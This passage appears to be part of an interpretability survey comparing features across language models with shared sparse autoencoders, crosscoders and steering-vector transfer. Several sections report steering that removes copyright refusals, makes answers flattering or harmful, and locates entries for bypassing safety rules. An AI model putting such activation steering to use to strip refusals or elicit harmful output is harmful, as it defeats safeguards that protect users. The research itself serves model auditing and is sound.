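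Relying on one score can also be misleading. Puri and colleagues took the 10% of labels for Llama 3.1 8B neurons that scored best when a model used them to predict activations, as in Bills and colleagues' test. These labels were only marginally better on clarity and responsiveness, and were worse on purity.

The language model that grades the labels makes mistakes too. GPT-4o mini, which graded most of these labels, agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated 0, but on only 79% of those it rated 2 and 45% of those it rated 1. The low agreement on texts rated 1 is one reason to drop that middle rating.

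### Testing SharedSAE's labels in four models

Ognev and colleagues used FADE to test whether a label written once works in all four of their models. They sampled 100 entries: 20 that fire on at least 1% of tokens, 60 that fire on 0.1% to 1%, and 20 rarer ones. They took the texts for labelling from one million aligned positions and scored the labels on 200,000 others.

They labelled the entries in two ways. For shared labels, they ranked texts by the models' joint vote and had a language model write one label per entry. For separate labels, they ranked texts by each model's own activations, which gave four labels per entry. They then kept only label-model pairs with a clarity of at least 0.9.

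To test whether labels transfer between models, they kept a shared label if it scored at least 0.9 in one or more models, then scored it in the others too. When the labels were separate, they chose the clearest of the four labels, kept it if it scored at least 0.9 in the model it came from, and applied it to all the models.

| Labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness | Share kept |
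|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, where they passed | 0.979 | 0.642 | 0.463 | 0.281 | 10.6% |
| Separate, where they passed | 0.976 | 0.629 | 0.438 | 0.217 | 21.7% |
| Four dedicated SAEs (range), where they passed | 0.954–0.975 | 0.558–0.625 | 0.373–0.451 | 0.320–0.414 | 4.1–10.2% |
| Shared, applied across models | 0.850 | 0.569 | 0.401 | 0.207 | 17.2% |
| Clearest separate label, applied across models | 0.894 | 0.597 | 0.422 | 0.205 | 30.0% |

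The first three rows count combinations of label and model, and the last two count entries. Shared labels passed about as often as labels for dedicated SAEs and scored about as well on responsiveness and purity, so sharing the dictionary doesn't seem to make entries harder to label. The comparison is rough, though. If the researchers also sampled about 100 entries from each dedicated SAE, only four to ten labels passed for each one. Shared labels scored lower on faithfulness than labels for any of the dedicated SAEs. The differences aren't statistically significant, but with so few labels a test would detect only large ones.

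The transfer scores are good, but they include models in which the label had already passed. If the average covers all four models, the clearest separate labels must still have a high mean clarity in the other three, between 0.86 and 0.89. Among the shared labels, about 17 entries passed in at least one model, and they account for all of the roughly 42 passing combinations of entry and model. In their remaining 26 or so combinations, clarity works out at about 0.64. A shared label that is clear in one model is therefore usually informative in the others, but not always reliable.

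Ognev and colleagues also compared the models without the 0.9 filter. Across entries, the correlation between shared labels' scores in one model and their scores in another averaged 0.93 for clarity, 0.92 for both responsiveness and purity, and only 0.37 for faithfulness. The high correlations mean that labels that score well in one model tend to score well in another. But a dictionary of poor labels could also produce high correlations if each label did about equally badly in every model, so the correlations are weak evidence of how good the labels are.

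### Why the labels that passed don't represent the dictionary

About 83% of the sampled entries had no shared label that reached 0.9 in any model. Some may have a clear meaning that the labelling model missed, and others may have no simple meaning. The threshold is also strict, since even Puri and colleagues' better labels averaged 0.57. But the transfer scores come only from the entries that passed, which are probably easier than the rest. For example, an entry that fires on the word "should" is easy to describe and would probably fire on it in almost any model trained on English. Entries for subtler things, such as a subtle kind of argument, are more likely to fail the filter and to differ between models.

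The sample also underrepresents entries that rarely fire. Only a fifth of the sampled entries fire on less than 0.1% of tokens, whereas 59% of the dictionary's entries fall below that level in every model. The sample therefore doesn't show that 17% of the whole dictionary has a usable shared label. Sharing a dictionary reduces the number of labels to write, but it is unclear how many of those labels are reliable in all four models.

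Other tests gave more favourable results, also on selected entries. Ognev and colleagues picked 90 entries and labelled each one separately for four models, using the texts where the entry was strongest in that model and without looking at the other models' labels. For 88 entries, all four labels named the same concept. Only 15 of the 90 were abstract topics or kinds of discourse, and the rest were words, phrases or grammatical patterns. High agreement was likely because the researchers had chosen most of the entries partly for how well their strengths correlated between models.

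Another test doesn't depend on written labels. The researchers sorted text positions into ten content categories, found the five entries in each model that best detected each category, and used the same entries as detectors in the other models. On average, the entries kept 100% of their average precision in the other models. Matched entries from dedicated SAEs kept 97%, so sharing a codebook added little on this test. The detectors were rather weak even in their own models, with average precisions from 0.15 to 0.43.

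Researchers can also start from a concept and look for an entry that matches it. Ognev and colleagues wrote eight pairs of contrasting texts for each of 13 concept families and looked for entries that responded in the right direction in all four models. They rejected most candidates because the texts those entries responded to most strongly were about a related topic rather than the concept itself. They present six entries that passed, including ones for hedging ("perhaps", "may be") and for hypothetical clauses. In three models attached to the dictionary later, these six entries responded in much the same way, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.99 with the original models. This is good evidence that a carefully checked name can hold in a new model, but these names were checked far more thoroughly than automatic labels usually are.

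### Good labels for networks that have learned nothing

Labels could also score highly because of patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training TopK SAEs on trained Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training, and others had new random weights similar in scale to the trained ones. Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 entries per SAE and took the fuzzing test.

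The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest models. As a control, the researchers replaced the input vectors with fresh noise at every token, so a word no longer had a consistent vector. Scores then fell to about chance.

A likely explanation is that a random network still preserves much of its input. It gives different occurrences of "the" at least partly similar vectors, so an SAE can find an entry for "the" and a language model can label it correctly. The researchers measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens. In the random networks, most entries fired on one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained models, activity was spread over more tokens in later layers, which would be expected if the entries there are more abstract. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high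 average score isn't enough to show that SAEs find something of interest in trained models, though they don't claim that SAEs find nothing.

Researchers have mostly accepted the result but questioned how much it shows. According to a comment in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others considered the result valid but thought that the labelling procedure could partly explain it. Karvonen and colleagues later added a random model to their own benchmark, *SAEBench* (2025), and used detection instead of fuzzing. The trained model scored only slightly higher. The difference was clearer when they tested whether entries captured meaningful properties of a text. SAEs on the random model did no better, and sometimes worse, than classifiers that read its hidden states directly, which suggests that the SAEs had found no useful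 abstract features.

Retraining SAEs is another way to tell a trained model's entries from a random model's. Gerasimov and colleagues also found high detection scores for SAEs on a random GPT-2. When they retrained the SAEs from another seed, those entries did not reappear, whereas many of the entries for the trained GPT-2 did. A good label is therefore more convincing if its entry reappears after retraining and responds to more than particular tokens.

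In a shared dictionary, a label can be correct in four models without showing that they learned the same concept. For example, the label "the word 'should'" may be accurate in all four, and even in an untrained network. Such a label is enough for someone who only wants to know when the entry fires.

### Why labels don't form a common vocabulary

Even accurate labels are hard to compare by their wording. One SharedSAE entry was labelled "possessive form" from Qwen3's or OLMo's texts and "possessive 's or whose" from Llama's. A program that compares the words might miss that these mean roughly the same thing. Another entry was labelled "marijuana or drug-related terms" in Qwen3 and "food or drug-related terms" in OLMo. This could reflect a real difference in what activates the entry, or only a slight difference in which texts activated it most strongly.

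The same label can also refer to different entries. "Word-initial uppercase fragment" is the shared label of two entries and Gemma's label for the possessive entry. Two other entries both respond to "United", an example of the feature splitting that also occurs in ordinary SAEs. If two separately labelled dictionaries each contained "United", it would be unclear which entries to match.

Labels also depend on the texts used to produce them. One SharedSAE entry got the label "using or a before handheld gps" from Qwen3's texts, while Gemma's label for it mentioned only the words "a" and "using". Qwen3's sample evidently included text about handheld GPS devices, which are unlikely to be part of the entry's general meaning. Shin and Kim labelled their entries from Wikipedia sentences and found several about how critics received films and albums, a standard topic in Wikipedia articles. The same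 entries might get other names if the texts that activated them most strongly came from medical records or computer code.

Labelling models add their own biases. Puri and colleagues warn that a language model might name an English entry after its concept alone, but add the name of the language when the same concept appears in an entry for another language. A reader comparing the two labels could then mistake a bias in the labelling model for a difference between the entries. Labels from different years or labs may also vary in breadth and quality because different models wrote them.

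A fixed list of names avoids synonyms, but only for concepts on the list. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) writes labels in a structured language instead of free text. This should make wording more consistent, but someone still has to decide how broad each description should be and check it against the entry's activity.

Differences in wording matter less in a shared dictionary, because each entry has the same number in every model. Researchers can rewrite a label, or keep several for the same entry, without losing track of which entries correspond. For separate dictionaries, comparing the texts that activate two entries is safer than comparing their names. In both cases, if a conclusion depends on a label, researchers need to test the label in the model they will apply it to, using texts that activate the entry weakly as well as those that activate it most strongly.

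## Can a shared dictionary show how two models differ?

A researcher who already understands one model could save a lot of work by studying only what differs in the next. Separately trained dictionaries work poorly for this because their labels vary and many entries have no match even when both dictionaries describe the same model. A crosscoder uses one set of entries for both models and measures how much each entry contributes to each model. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024), which they described as preliminary. Researchers have mostly used it to compare a base model with its chat version, but *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses it to follow concepts through the stages of a model's training.

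### One set of strengths, two decoders

For each token, the encoder reads the hidden states *h* of both models and gives every entry *j* a single strength:

$$f_j=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}}\cdot h^{\text{base}}+e_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{chat}}+b_j\big).$$

Each model has its own decoder vector *d* for the entry. The strengths are the same for both models, unlike in SharedSAE, so a difference between the models can only appear in their decoder vectors.

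The original training objective combines the two reconstruction errors with a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert h^{\text{base}}-\hat h^{\text{base}}\rVert^2+\lVert h^{\text{chat}}-\hat h^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big).$$

The penalty keeps most entries at zero. It adds the lengths of the two vectors, so it pushes a short vector toward zero much more strongly than an ordinary SAE trained on both states joined together would. If the lengths are 1 and 0.1, their sum is 1.1, and removing the short vector lowers it by 0.1. The joined vector has a length of about 1.005, so removing the short part would lower it by only about 0.005. The crosscoder therefore tends to set a vector to zero when its model makes little use of the entry.

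Researchers use the relative lengths to classify entries:

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\big)}\right).$$

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) classifies an entry as shared if its score is between 0.4 and 0.6, chat-only if it is at least 0.9, and base-only if it is at most 0.1. If both vectors have length 2, the score is 0.5 and the entry is shared. If the chat vector has length 2 and the base vector has length 0.1, the score is 0.975 and the entry is chat-only. Swapping those lengths gives a score of 0.025, so the entry is base-only. If the chat vector has length 2 and the base vector has length 1, the score is 0.75 and the entry belongs to none of these classes.

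### How the penalty makes shared entries look exclusive

Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 73,728 entries on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. By the length measure, 3,176 entries were chat-only. They suspected that many of these concepts were also in the base model, and identified two ways the penalty could hide them.

They call the first one "complete shrinkage". Suppose an entry fires with strength 1 and the concept really contributes a vector of length 3 to the chat model's state and 1 to the base model's. These lengths would give a score of 0.83, so the entry would not count as chat-only. If λ is 2, the loss for a chat decoder vector of length ℓ is (3 − ℓ)² + 2ℓ, which is lowest at ℓ = 2. For the base model, the loss is (1 − ℓ)² + 2ℓ = 1 + ℓ², which is lowest at ℓ = 0. Training therefore shrinks the base vector to zero, the score becomes exactly 1, and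 the base model's share of the concept ends up in the reconstruction error.

The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two entries. Suppose the concept has strength 5 and a vector of length 1 in each model. One shared entry adds a penalty of 5 × (1 + 1) = 10. A chat-only entry and a base-only entry that fire together add the same penalty, 5 × 1 + 5 × 1 = 10, and rebuild the states equally well. The objective therefore doesn't favor the shared entry, and training may produce two entries that each look exclusive to one model.

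This also happens when both models have a concept but use it on partly different texts. Ideally the crosscoder would learn three entries, one for the texts in common and one for each model's remaining texts, but it can achieve the same loss with just two exclusive entries. The Gemma crosscoder had 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only entry with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two entries fired mainly in different contexts, so some pairs do reflect a difference in when the models use a concept, though not in whether they have it.

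### Looking for the entry in the other model

To test a chat-only entry, Minder and colleagues take its chat vector and find the multiple β that best fits the base model's states:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\big\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\rVert^2.$$

They do the same for the chat model's states and divide the first result by the second. Suppose an entry fires with strength 1 on 100 tokens. The chat model's states contain the concept at size 2 on all 100 tokens, and the base model's states contain it at size 2 on only 40. In this simple case β is the average size, which is 2 for the chat model and 0.8 for the base model, so the ratio is 0.4. A ratio near 0 supports the claim that the entry is chat-only, and a ratio near 1 means the concept is equally present in both models.

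The researchers then repeat the fit separately on the part of the base model's state that the crosscoder rebuilt and the part it failed to rebuild. If shrinkage removed the base vector, the concept should show up in the part that was not rebuilt. If the crosscoder split the entry, the concept should show up in the rebuilt part, where other entries supply it.

To fix this, they replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed average number of entries per token. BatchTopK doesn't directly push short vectors to zero. It also discourages splitting a concept, because two entries take up two of the limited places, while one shared entry takes up only one. The table compares the methods on five pairs of models. An exclusive entry counts as false if its ratio is above 0.6.

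| Fine-tuned model | Exclusive entries with penalty | Of these, false | Exclusive entries with BatchTopK | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

Between half and nearly all of the exclusive entries found with the penalty are therefore false. BatchTopK finds far fewer exclusive entries at the 0.9 limit, but this doesn't mean it misses more real ones. Among the 3,176 most chat-leaning entries from each Gemma crosscoder, 979 from the BatchTopK crosscoder had low ratios (below 0.4) on both parts of the state, compared with 201 from the one trained with the penalty.

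They also tested whether these entries account for the chat model's behaviour. They added the entries' chat vectors to the base model's state, ran the chat model's upper layers on the result and compared the predictions with the chat model's own. Near the start of an answer, the more chat-leaning half of the BatchTopK entries closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, and the other half closed 6%. In the dictionary trained with the penalty, ranking entries by decoder length didn't separate useful entries from useless ones.

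Many of the BatchTopK entries have a clear meaning. One fires when a user states something false, and another fires on questions about Gemma's own feelings. But the dictionary doesn't contain the whole difference between the models. Over full answers, replacing only the part of the state that the crosscoder failed to rebuild closed slightly more of the gap than using all its entries. The researchers also can't tell whether chat training created a concept or the chat model uses an older one in new situations.

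### A bias towards shared entries

BatchTopK has its own bias toward entries that both models use. If one entry reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, BatchTopK selects it over an entry that reduces the error by 1.0 in only one model. This may partly explain why the method found no exclusive entries in the medical and reasoning models. When Minder and colleagues selected entries separately for each model, they found more chat-only entries, but also more split ones, and no more real differences.

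Such competition may also affect what exclusive entries look like. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, another early report from Anthropic, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) found that exclusive entries tend to fire more often than shared ones and to mix several meanings, which makes them hard to interpret. A likely reason is that an entry useful to only one model must be useful on many tokens to be worth including, and an entry that covers several concepts is more likely to be.

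Their remedy is to reserve some entries for what the models have in common. Each of these entries has the same decoder vector in both models and a penalty that is typically 10% to 20% of the usual one, so it can fire often. These entries are meant to absorb most of the shared variation so the other entries can represent differences more precisely.

### Reserving places for differences

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) instead reserves part of the dictionary for entries exclusive to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken present their work as the first use of crosscoders on models with different architectures. They compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. They aligned the tokens with the same kind of text matching as SharedSAE, and the matching succeeded for more than 99%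 of 1,000 test texts. They also scaled the models' states to similar lengths.

The dedicated feature crosscoder has 131,072 entries. About 5% belong only to model A, 5% only to model B, and the rest are shared. The crosscoder rebuilds each model's state from that model's own entries and the shared ones. An entry reserved for A has no decoder vector in B, so training to reduce B's errors can't turn it into a shared entry. In a standard crosscoder trained on Llama and Qwen, the 500 entries weighted most towards Llama still had on average 11% of their total decoder length in Qwen.

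Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 51 were exclusive to each model. To imitate a different architecture, they applied a random linear transformation and a shift to the second model's concept vectors. The new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with reserved shared entries, especially when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts. It also usually produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts placed in an exclusive part of the dictionary or entries that matched no concept. The researchers accept the extra false positives for safety audits, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a false alarm.

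On Llama and Qwen, the two designs rebuilt the states equally well, with a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.817. The researchers checked whether the shared entries have the same meaning in both models. They took a direction that makes Llama flatter the user, expressed it through the ten shared entries closest to it, and used Qwen's vectors for those entries to steer Qwen. Qwen's answers became similarly flattering.

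### The named differences

In the first comparison, each model's exclusive part had 6,553 entries. Of these, 4,133 of Llama's and 5,129 of Qwen's were active and interpretable. Claude, a language model, flagged 351 of these Llama entries and 251 of the Qwen entries as potentially important. The researchers then chose a handful with clear meanings and effects. The table also includes entries from the second comparison.

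| Model | Entry | Result of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Strengthening it produced propaganda-like answers; suppressing it produced more open ones |
| Qwen3 | Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending (three entries) | Strengthening each produced text in line with the party's position, even after "What's on your mind?" |
| Llama 3.1 | American exceptionalism | Strengthening it produced claims of American superiority |
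| GPT-OSS | ChatGPT identity | Strengthening it made answers identify the model as ChatGPT |
| GPT-OSS | Refusal on copyright grounds | Strengthening it led to a refusal to give a sandwich recipe; suppressing it removed refusals |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | As for Qwen3 |

The researchers tested the Chinese and American alignment entries on 30 questions each, and Claude rated the answers at a range of steering strengths. Each entry had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. They tested the copyright entry on 30 requests for protected texts and 30 harmless questions. When they suppressed this entry, the model rarely copied the texts accurately. It mostly invented them and became less coherent.

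The copyright entry is probably the most encouraging result, because the researchers hadn't known about this difference beforehand. Earlier work had led them to expect the political entries. The DeepSeek result is only partly a replication, since the DeepSeek model is built on a Qwen3 model.

When the researchers trained the first crosscoder with two more random seeds, not all the entries reappeared. They found the party entry in all three runs, although in one run the closest entry covered authoritarian governments in general. The American entry and the three narrower Chinese entries each appeared in two of the three.

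### Exclusive to both models

Many of the other exclusive entries are doubtful, because Llama's part and Qwen's part both have entries for hacking, sexual content, violence, medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the two models may handle the same concept through different internal mechanisms. A simpler explanation is that the design reserves thousands of places for exclusive entries, and training will use them whether or not the models have thousands of differences. Training can therefore learn one concept twice, once in each part, which is the same splitting that occurs with the length penalty.

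The researchers' exclusivity score doesn't settle the matter. To compute it, they train a direct linear map between the two models' states, separately from the crosscoder, and use it to translate an entry's vector into the other model. They then steer both models, and Claude rates how similar the effects are from 1 to 5. The score is 6 minus that rating, so completely different effects score 5. All the named entries in the table scored 5.

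But a poor translation also scores 5. One such entry makes Llama write about floating islands, while the translated vector makes Qwen repeat broken sentences about "the user". A random sample of entries with the top score includes hiking trails and winter weather for Llama, and leap years and the web framework Django for Qwen. Both models surely know about all four topics. The weak effect of the political entries in the other model has the same problem. An exclusive entry has no vector in that model, so the test has to use a translated one.

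### Shared entries that point in opposite directions

The opposite error, counting a difference as shared, is also possible. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compares a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, with a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks. Both models have five layers and were trained from scratch on a billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories.

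A standard crosscoder classed many entries as shared even though their two decoder vectors were almost at right angles. The researchers took this as a sign that the method overestimates what the models share. They switched to BatchTopK with reserved shared entries and had to set the penalty on those entries at about 70% of the usual one, because reconstruction was poor at the 10% to 20% that had worked for fine-tuned models. The final version reached a fraction of variance explained of about 0.87. It had 18,940 shared entries, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the mixture of experts.

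The reserved shared entries point the same way in both models because training forces them to. Most of the other shared entries don't, and some point in almost exactly opposite directions. The length measure can't detect this, because a vector and its opposite are equally long.

Two models trained from scratch have unrelated coordinates, so vectors at right angles in the two models could easily represent the same concept. Vectors that are almost exactly opposite are harder to explain by chance, and the reserved entries may cause them. For example, if a concept adds (1, 1) to the dense model's state and (1, −1) to the other's, a reserved entry can add (1, 0) to both. A second entry then has to add (0, 1) to the dense model's state and (0, −1) to the other's. This second entry scores 0.5 and counts as shared, although it only corrects for the difference between the models.

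The counts are therefore weak evidence that the mixture of experts has fewer features of its own. Unlike the scores for fine-tuned models, these scores didn't form three clear groups, so the researchers' limits of 0.3 and 0.7 are rather arbitrary. The researchers also didn't check what the entries mean. They conclude that the mixture of experts has more specialised features, but its exclusive entries fire more often than the shared ones, which could equally mean that those entries are broad or mix several concepts.

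### When is "only model A has this concept" a finding?

An exclusive entry is weak evidence that two models differ if training could have produced it even when both models had the concept. This could easily happen with the length penalty, because splitting a shared concept into separate entries doesn't increase the penalty. It could also happen with places reserved for exclusive entries, because something has to fill them. BatchTopK without reserved places mostly discourages exclusive entries, so one that appears anyway is much stronger evidence of a difference. But because this method discourages them, finding none is weak evidence that the models are alike.

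One could estimate how many entries falsely appear exclusive to one model by training the crosscoder on a model and a copy of it with rotated coordinates. The two would have the same concepts, so any exclusive entry would be an artifact of the crosscoder's training. If a comparison of two real models produced about as many exclusive entries, there would be little reason to believe that any particular one reflected a real difference without further tests.

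Even an entry that is truly exclusive to one model usually doesn't show that the other model lacks the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that they found a direction in Qwen with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, and that Llama may still contain information about the party's positions. To show that a model lacks a concept, one would have to look for it without the crosscoder, for instance with a classifier trained on that model's own states.

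By these standards, the evidence that Qwen's party entry reflects a real difference in behaviour is fairly good. A similar entry appeared in every run, and the researchers found no counterpart among Llama's exclusive entries. Qwen also censors without any steering, and steering with the entry changes that censorship. For the floating islands, the only evidence is a failed translation.

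## Does an entry do the same work in every model?

Steering with Qwen's party entry changed the model's answers, so that entry can affect behaviour. But for entries that several models share, most of the evidence is about when they fire. Suppose an entry for legal text fires on contracts in models A and B, and a classifier can recognise contracts from either model's hidden states. Neither finding would show that the models use the entry. Model A might use it to choose formal words, while model B gets the formal style from the preceding sentence.

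### Three tests of use

One test is to remove the entry, by setting its strength to zero or subtracting its direction from the hidden state, and see whether the model's predictions change. If they do, the model used the entry for that text. If they don't, the model may not have used the entry, or it may have had the same information elsewhere.

Steering with an entry, by contrast, can work even if the model hardly uses that entry in normal operation. Replacing the whole hidden state with its reconstruction tests whether the dictionary preserves the information the model uses, but doesn't show what any single entry does.

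### Entries that detect and entries that act

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give each entry one score for how well it detects words and another for how strongly it makes the model write them. They apply the logit lens to the entry's decoder direction to list the 20 tokens it promotes most. The input score, which measures detection, is the share of the entry's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list.

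For the output score, they strengthen the entry while the model reads a neutral prompt ("In my experience,"). They then find the token from the list that ranks highest among the model's predictions. If its rank is *r*, its probability is *p* and the vocabulary has |*V*| tokens, the score is

$$S_{\text{out}}=P_{\text{steered}}-P_{\text{normal}},\qquad P=\left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p.$$

An entry rarely has both a high input score and a high output score. One entry in Gemma 2 for the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Strengthening it moderately has no clear effect, and strengthening it a lot makes the model repeat "school", as if continuing from the word "primary". An entry for "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and strengthening it produces fluent text about hair. High input scores occur mostly in the first half of the model,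 and high output scores mostly in the last third.

Ognev and colleagues computed both scores for labelled entries of SharedSAE. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.52 for input scores and 0.48 for output scores. An entry that scores high in one model therefore tends to score high in another, but one model's score accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other's. Even a perfect correlation would not show whether the entry promotes the same words in both models, because each score uses a list of tokens specific to that model.

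Ognev and colleagues tested this more directly on 280 entries, most of which they had selected for being active in similar contexts across models. They added each entry's direction to the hidden state in every model and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19 out of 1, compared with 0.00 for mismatched entries. This somewhat understates the agreement because it counts only tokens with the same spelling. For example, an entry for geological layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and the equivalent Chinese words in Qwen3. Some entries also failed, such as those for word fragments, which promoted incoherent sets of tokens in every model.

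The label scores also suggest that it is much easier to find an entry that fires on the same concept in four models than one that has the same effect in all of them. The shared labels scored lowest on faithfulness, FADE's measure of an entry's effect, at 0.28, and this score varied the most across models. Labels for dedicated SAEs also score low on faithfulness, so sharing the dictionary is probably not the main cause.

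### Steering four models with the same entry

Ognev and colleagues also steered each model with 12 labelled entries. They scaled the dose *α* so that a dose of 1 adds an entry at about its usual strength when it is highly active in that model. The models continued 16 prompts, and a jury of language models rated the texts with no indication of which had been steered.

At a dose of 1, the share of texts showing the concept rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model, and the texts stayed about as coherent as before. At a dose of 2, the share rose by 30 to 42 points, but coherence fell from around 4 out of 5 to between 2.2 and 2.7. At a dose of 4, the texts became incoherent. Adding random entries of the same size changed the share by at most 4 points, so the effect depends on the direction. The coherence figures exclude Gemma because its texts were rated incoherent even without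 steering.

Entries for broad topics and styles were best at steering the models. At a dose of 2, geology and writing in capitals worked in all four models, and religion, war reporting and nutrition each worked in three. Entries that detect particular tokens or positions, such as month names, large quantities and the years in citations, did not work at any dose. This fits Arad and colleagues' distinction between the two roles. These entries are also among the easiest to label, so an accurate label doesn't reliably indicate that an entry can steer.

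### Carrying a steering vector to another model

Researchers can also transfer a concept between models without a dictionary. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, compute a steering vector in one model from pairs of texts that differ in a concept, such as a happy and a sad version of the same prompt. They then translate the vector with a matrix *T*, which they fit by least squares so that it turns the source model's hidden states *H*<sub>s</sub> into the target model's states *H*<sub>t</sub> for the same texts:

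$$T=\arg\min_{T'}\lVert H_t-H_sT'\rVert.$$

The paper tests eleven concepts on the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Seven concern an assistant's conduct, such as refusal, sycophancy and corrigibility (accepting correction by people). The other four are harmfulness, fairness, happiness and fear. The paper states that the translated vectors failed in 4 of 216 cases, but in its main table they gave worse results than no steering in 10 of 108 comparisons. In all ten, the target model's own steering vector also made the result worse, so translation is probably not the cause.

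This success is less impressive than it looks, because Huang and colleagues fitted *T* on the same texts that define the concept. If there are fewer texts than numbers in a hidden state, *T* can usually fit every text exactly. For most of the concepts, the steering vector is the average difference between the positive and negative texts, so translating it gives

$$\frac1n\sum_i\big(h^{+}_{s,i}-h^{-}_{s,i}\big)T=\frac1n\sum_i\big(h^{+}_{t,i}-h^{-}_{t,i}\big).$$

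The right-hand side is the target model's own steering vector, so an exact fit would make the transfer work even if the two models represented the concept in unrelated ways.

Fitting the map on texts about a different concept is a much better test. With maps fitted this way, 22 of the 108 results were worse than without steering. The table shows the share of harmful answers when the researchers steered towards harmfulness, with one figure for each of the two source models.

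| Target model | No steering | Own vector | Translated, map from same concept | Translated, map from another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 96% | 96%, 96% | 94%, 36% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 88% | 90%, 88% | 42%, 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 100% | 96%, 98% | 38%, 64% |

The effect is usually much weaker when the map is fitted on unrelated texts, but it is still large, so some of the correspondence between the models must extend beyond the texts used to fit the map. Atlas-Alignment's steering results also support this, because they come from a rotation fitted on general sentences.

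The same direction can also have a stronger effect in one model than in another. A harmfulness vector from Qwen2 0.5B made at most 54% of that model's own answers harmful, but when translated into Qwen2 7B, it made more than 85% of the larger model's answers harmful. The map used for translation was fitted on the same concept, so this result is weak evidence that the two models represent harmfulness alike.

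### Similar states without the same reasoning

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, argue that models can have similar hidden states and still reason differently. They studied 16 models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Their main measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). If *X* and *Y* contain two models' hidden states, with one row per problem and the average subtracted, it is

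$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}.$$

Two models score 1 if their arrangements of the problems differ only by rotation or uniform scaling. They score 0 if no coordinate of one model's states correlates with any coordinate of the other's.

The researchers split each model at the first layer where a classifier could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. Average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode a problem in similar ways but compute their answers differently. CKA was also higher on problems that most models failed (0.897) than on those most solved (0.830). Mathematics was an exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The researchers suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must use similar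 ones.

The researchers then tested whether the models use what they share. A classifier trained to predict whether one model would answer correctly was right 66% of the time when applied to another, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the classifier relied on changed only 1.5% of the models' answers, but that test was limited to the five problems that all 14 models in the main group had solved. On the 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5% of answers changed.

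This is weak evidence that models don't use what they share. The classifier beat guessing by only three points, so it had found little shared information to remove. Information about whether an answer will be correct is also an odd choice for this test, because a model doesn't need it to produce the answer. Removing the concepts in the problem itself, such as the quantities or the relation between them, would be a better test of shared reasoning.

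The CKA figures are also hard to interpret. Untrained models had a CKA of 0.864, higher than the 0.612 for trained models in the same comparison, so a high score can come from the architecture and input alone. The paper also reports 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the decision point. Ognev and colleagues found considerable agreement even at about 85% depth, where a linear map between two models' states explained 61% of the variation on average. They used ordinary web text, so the late layers could still diverge more on reasoning problems.

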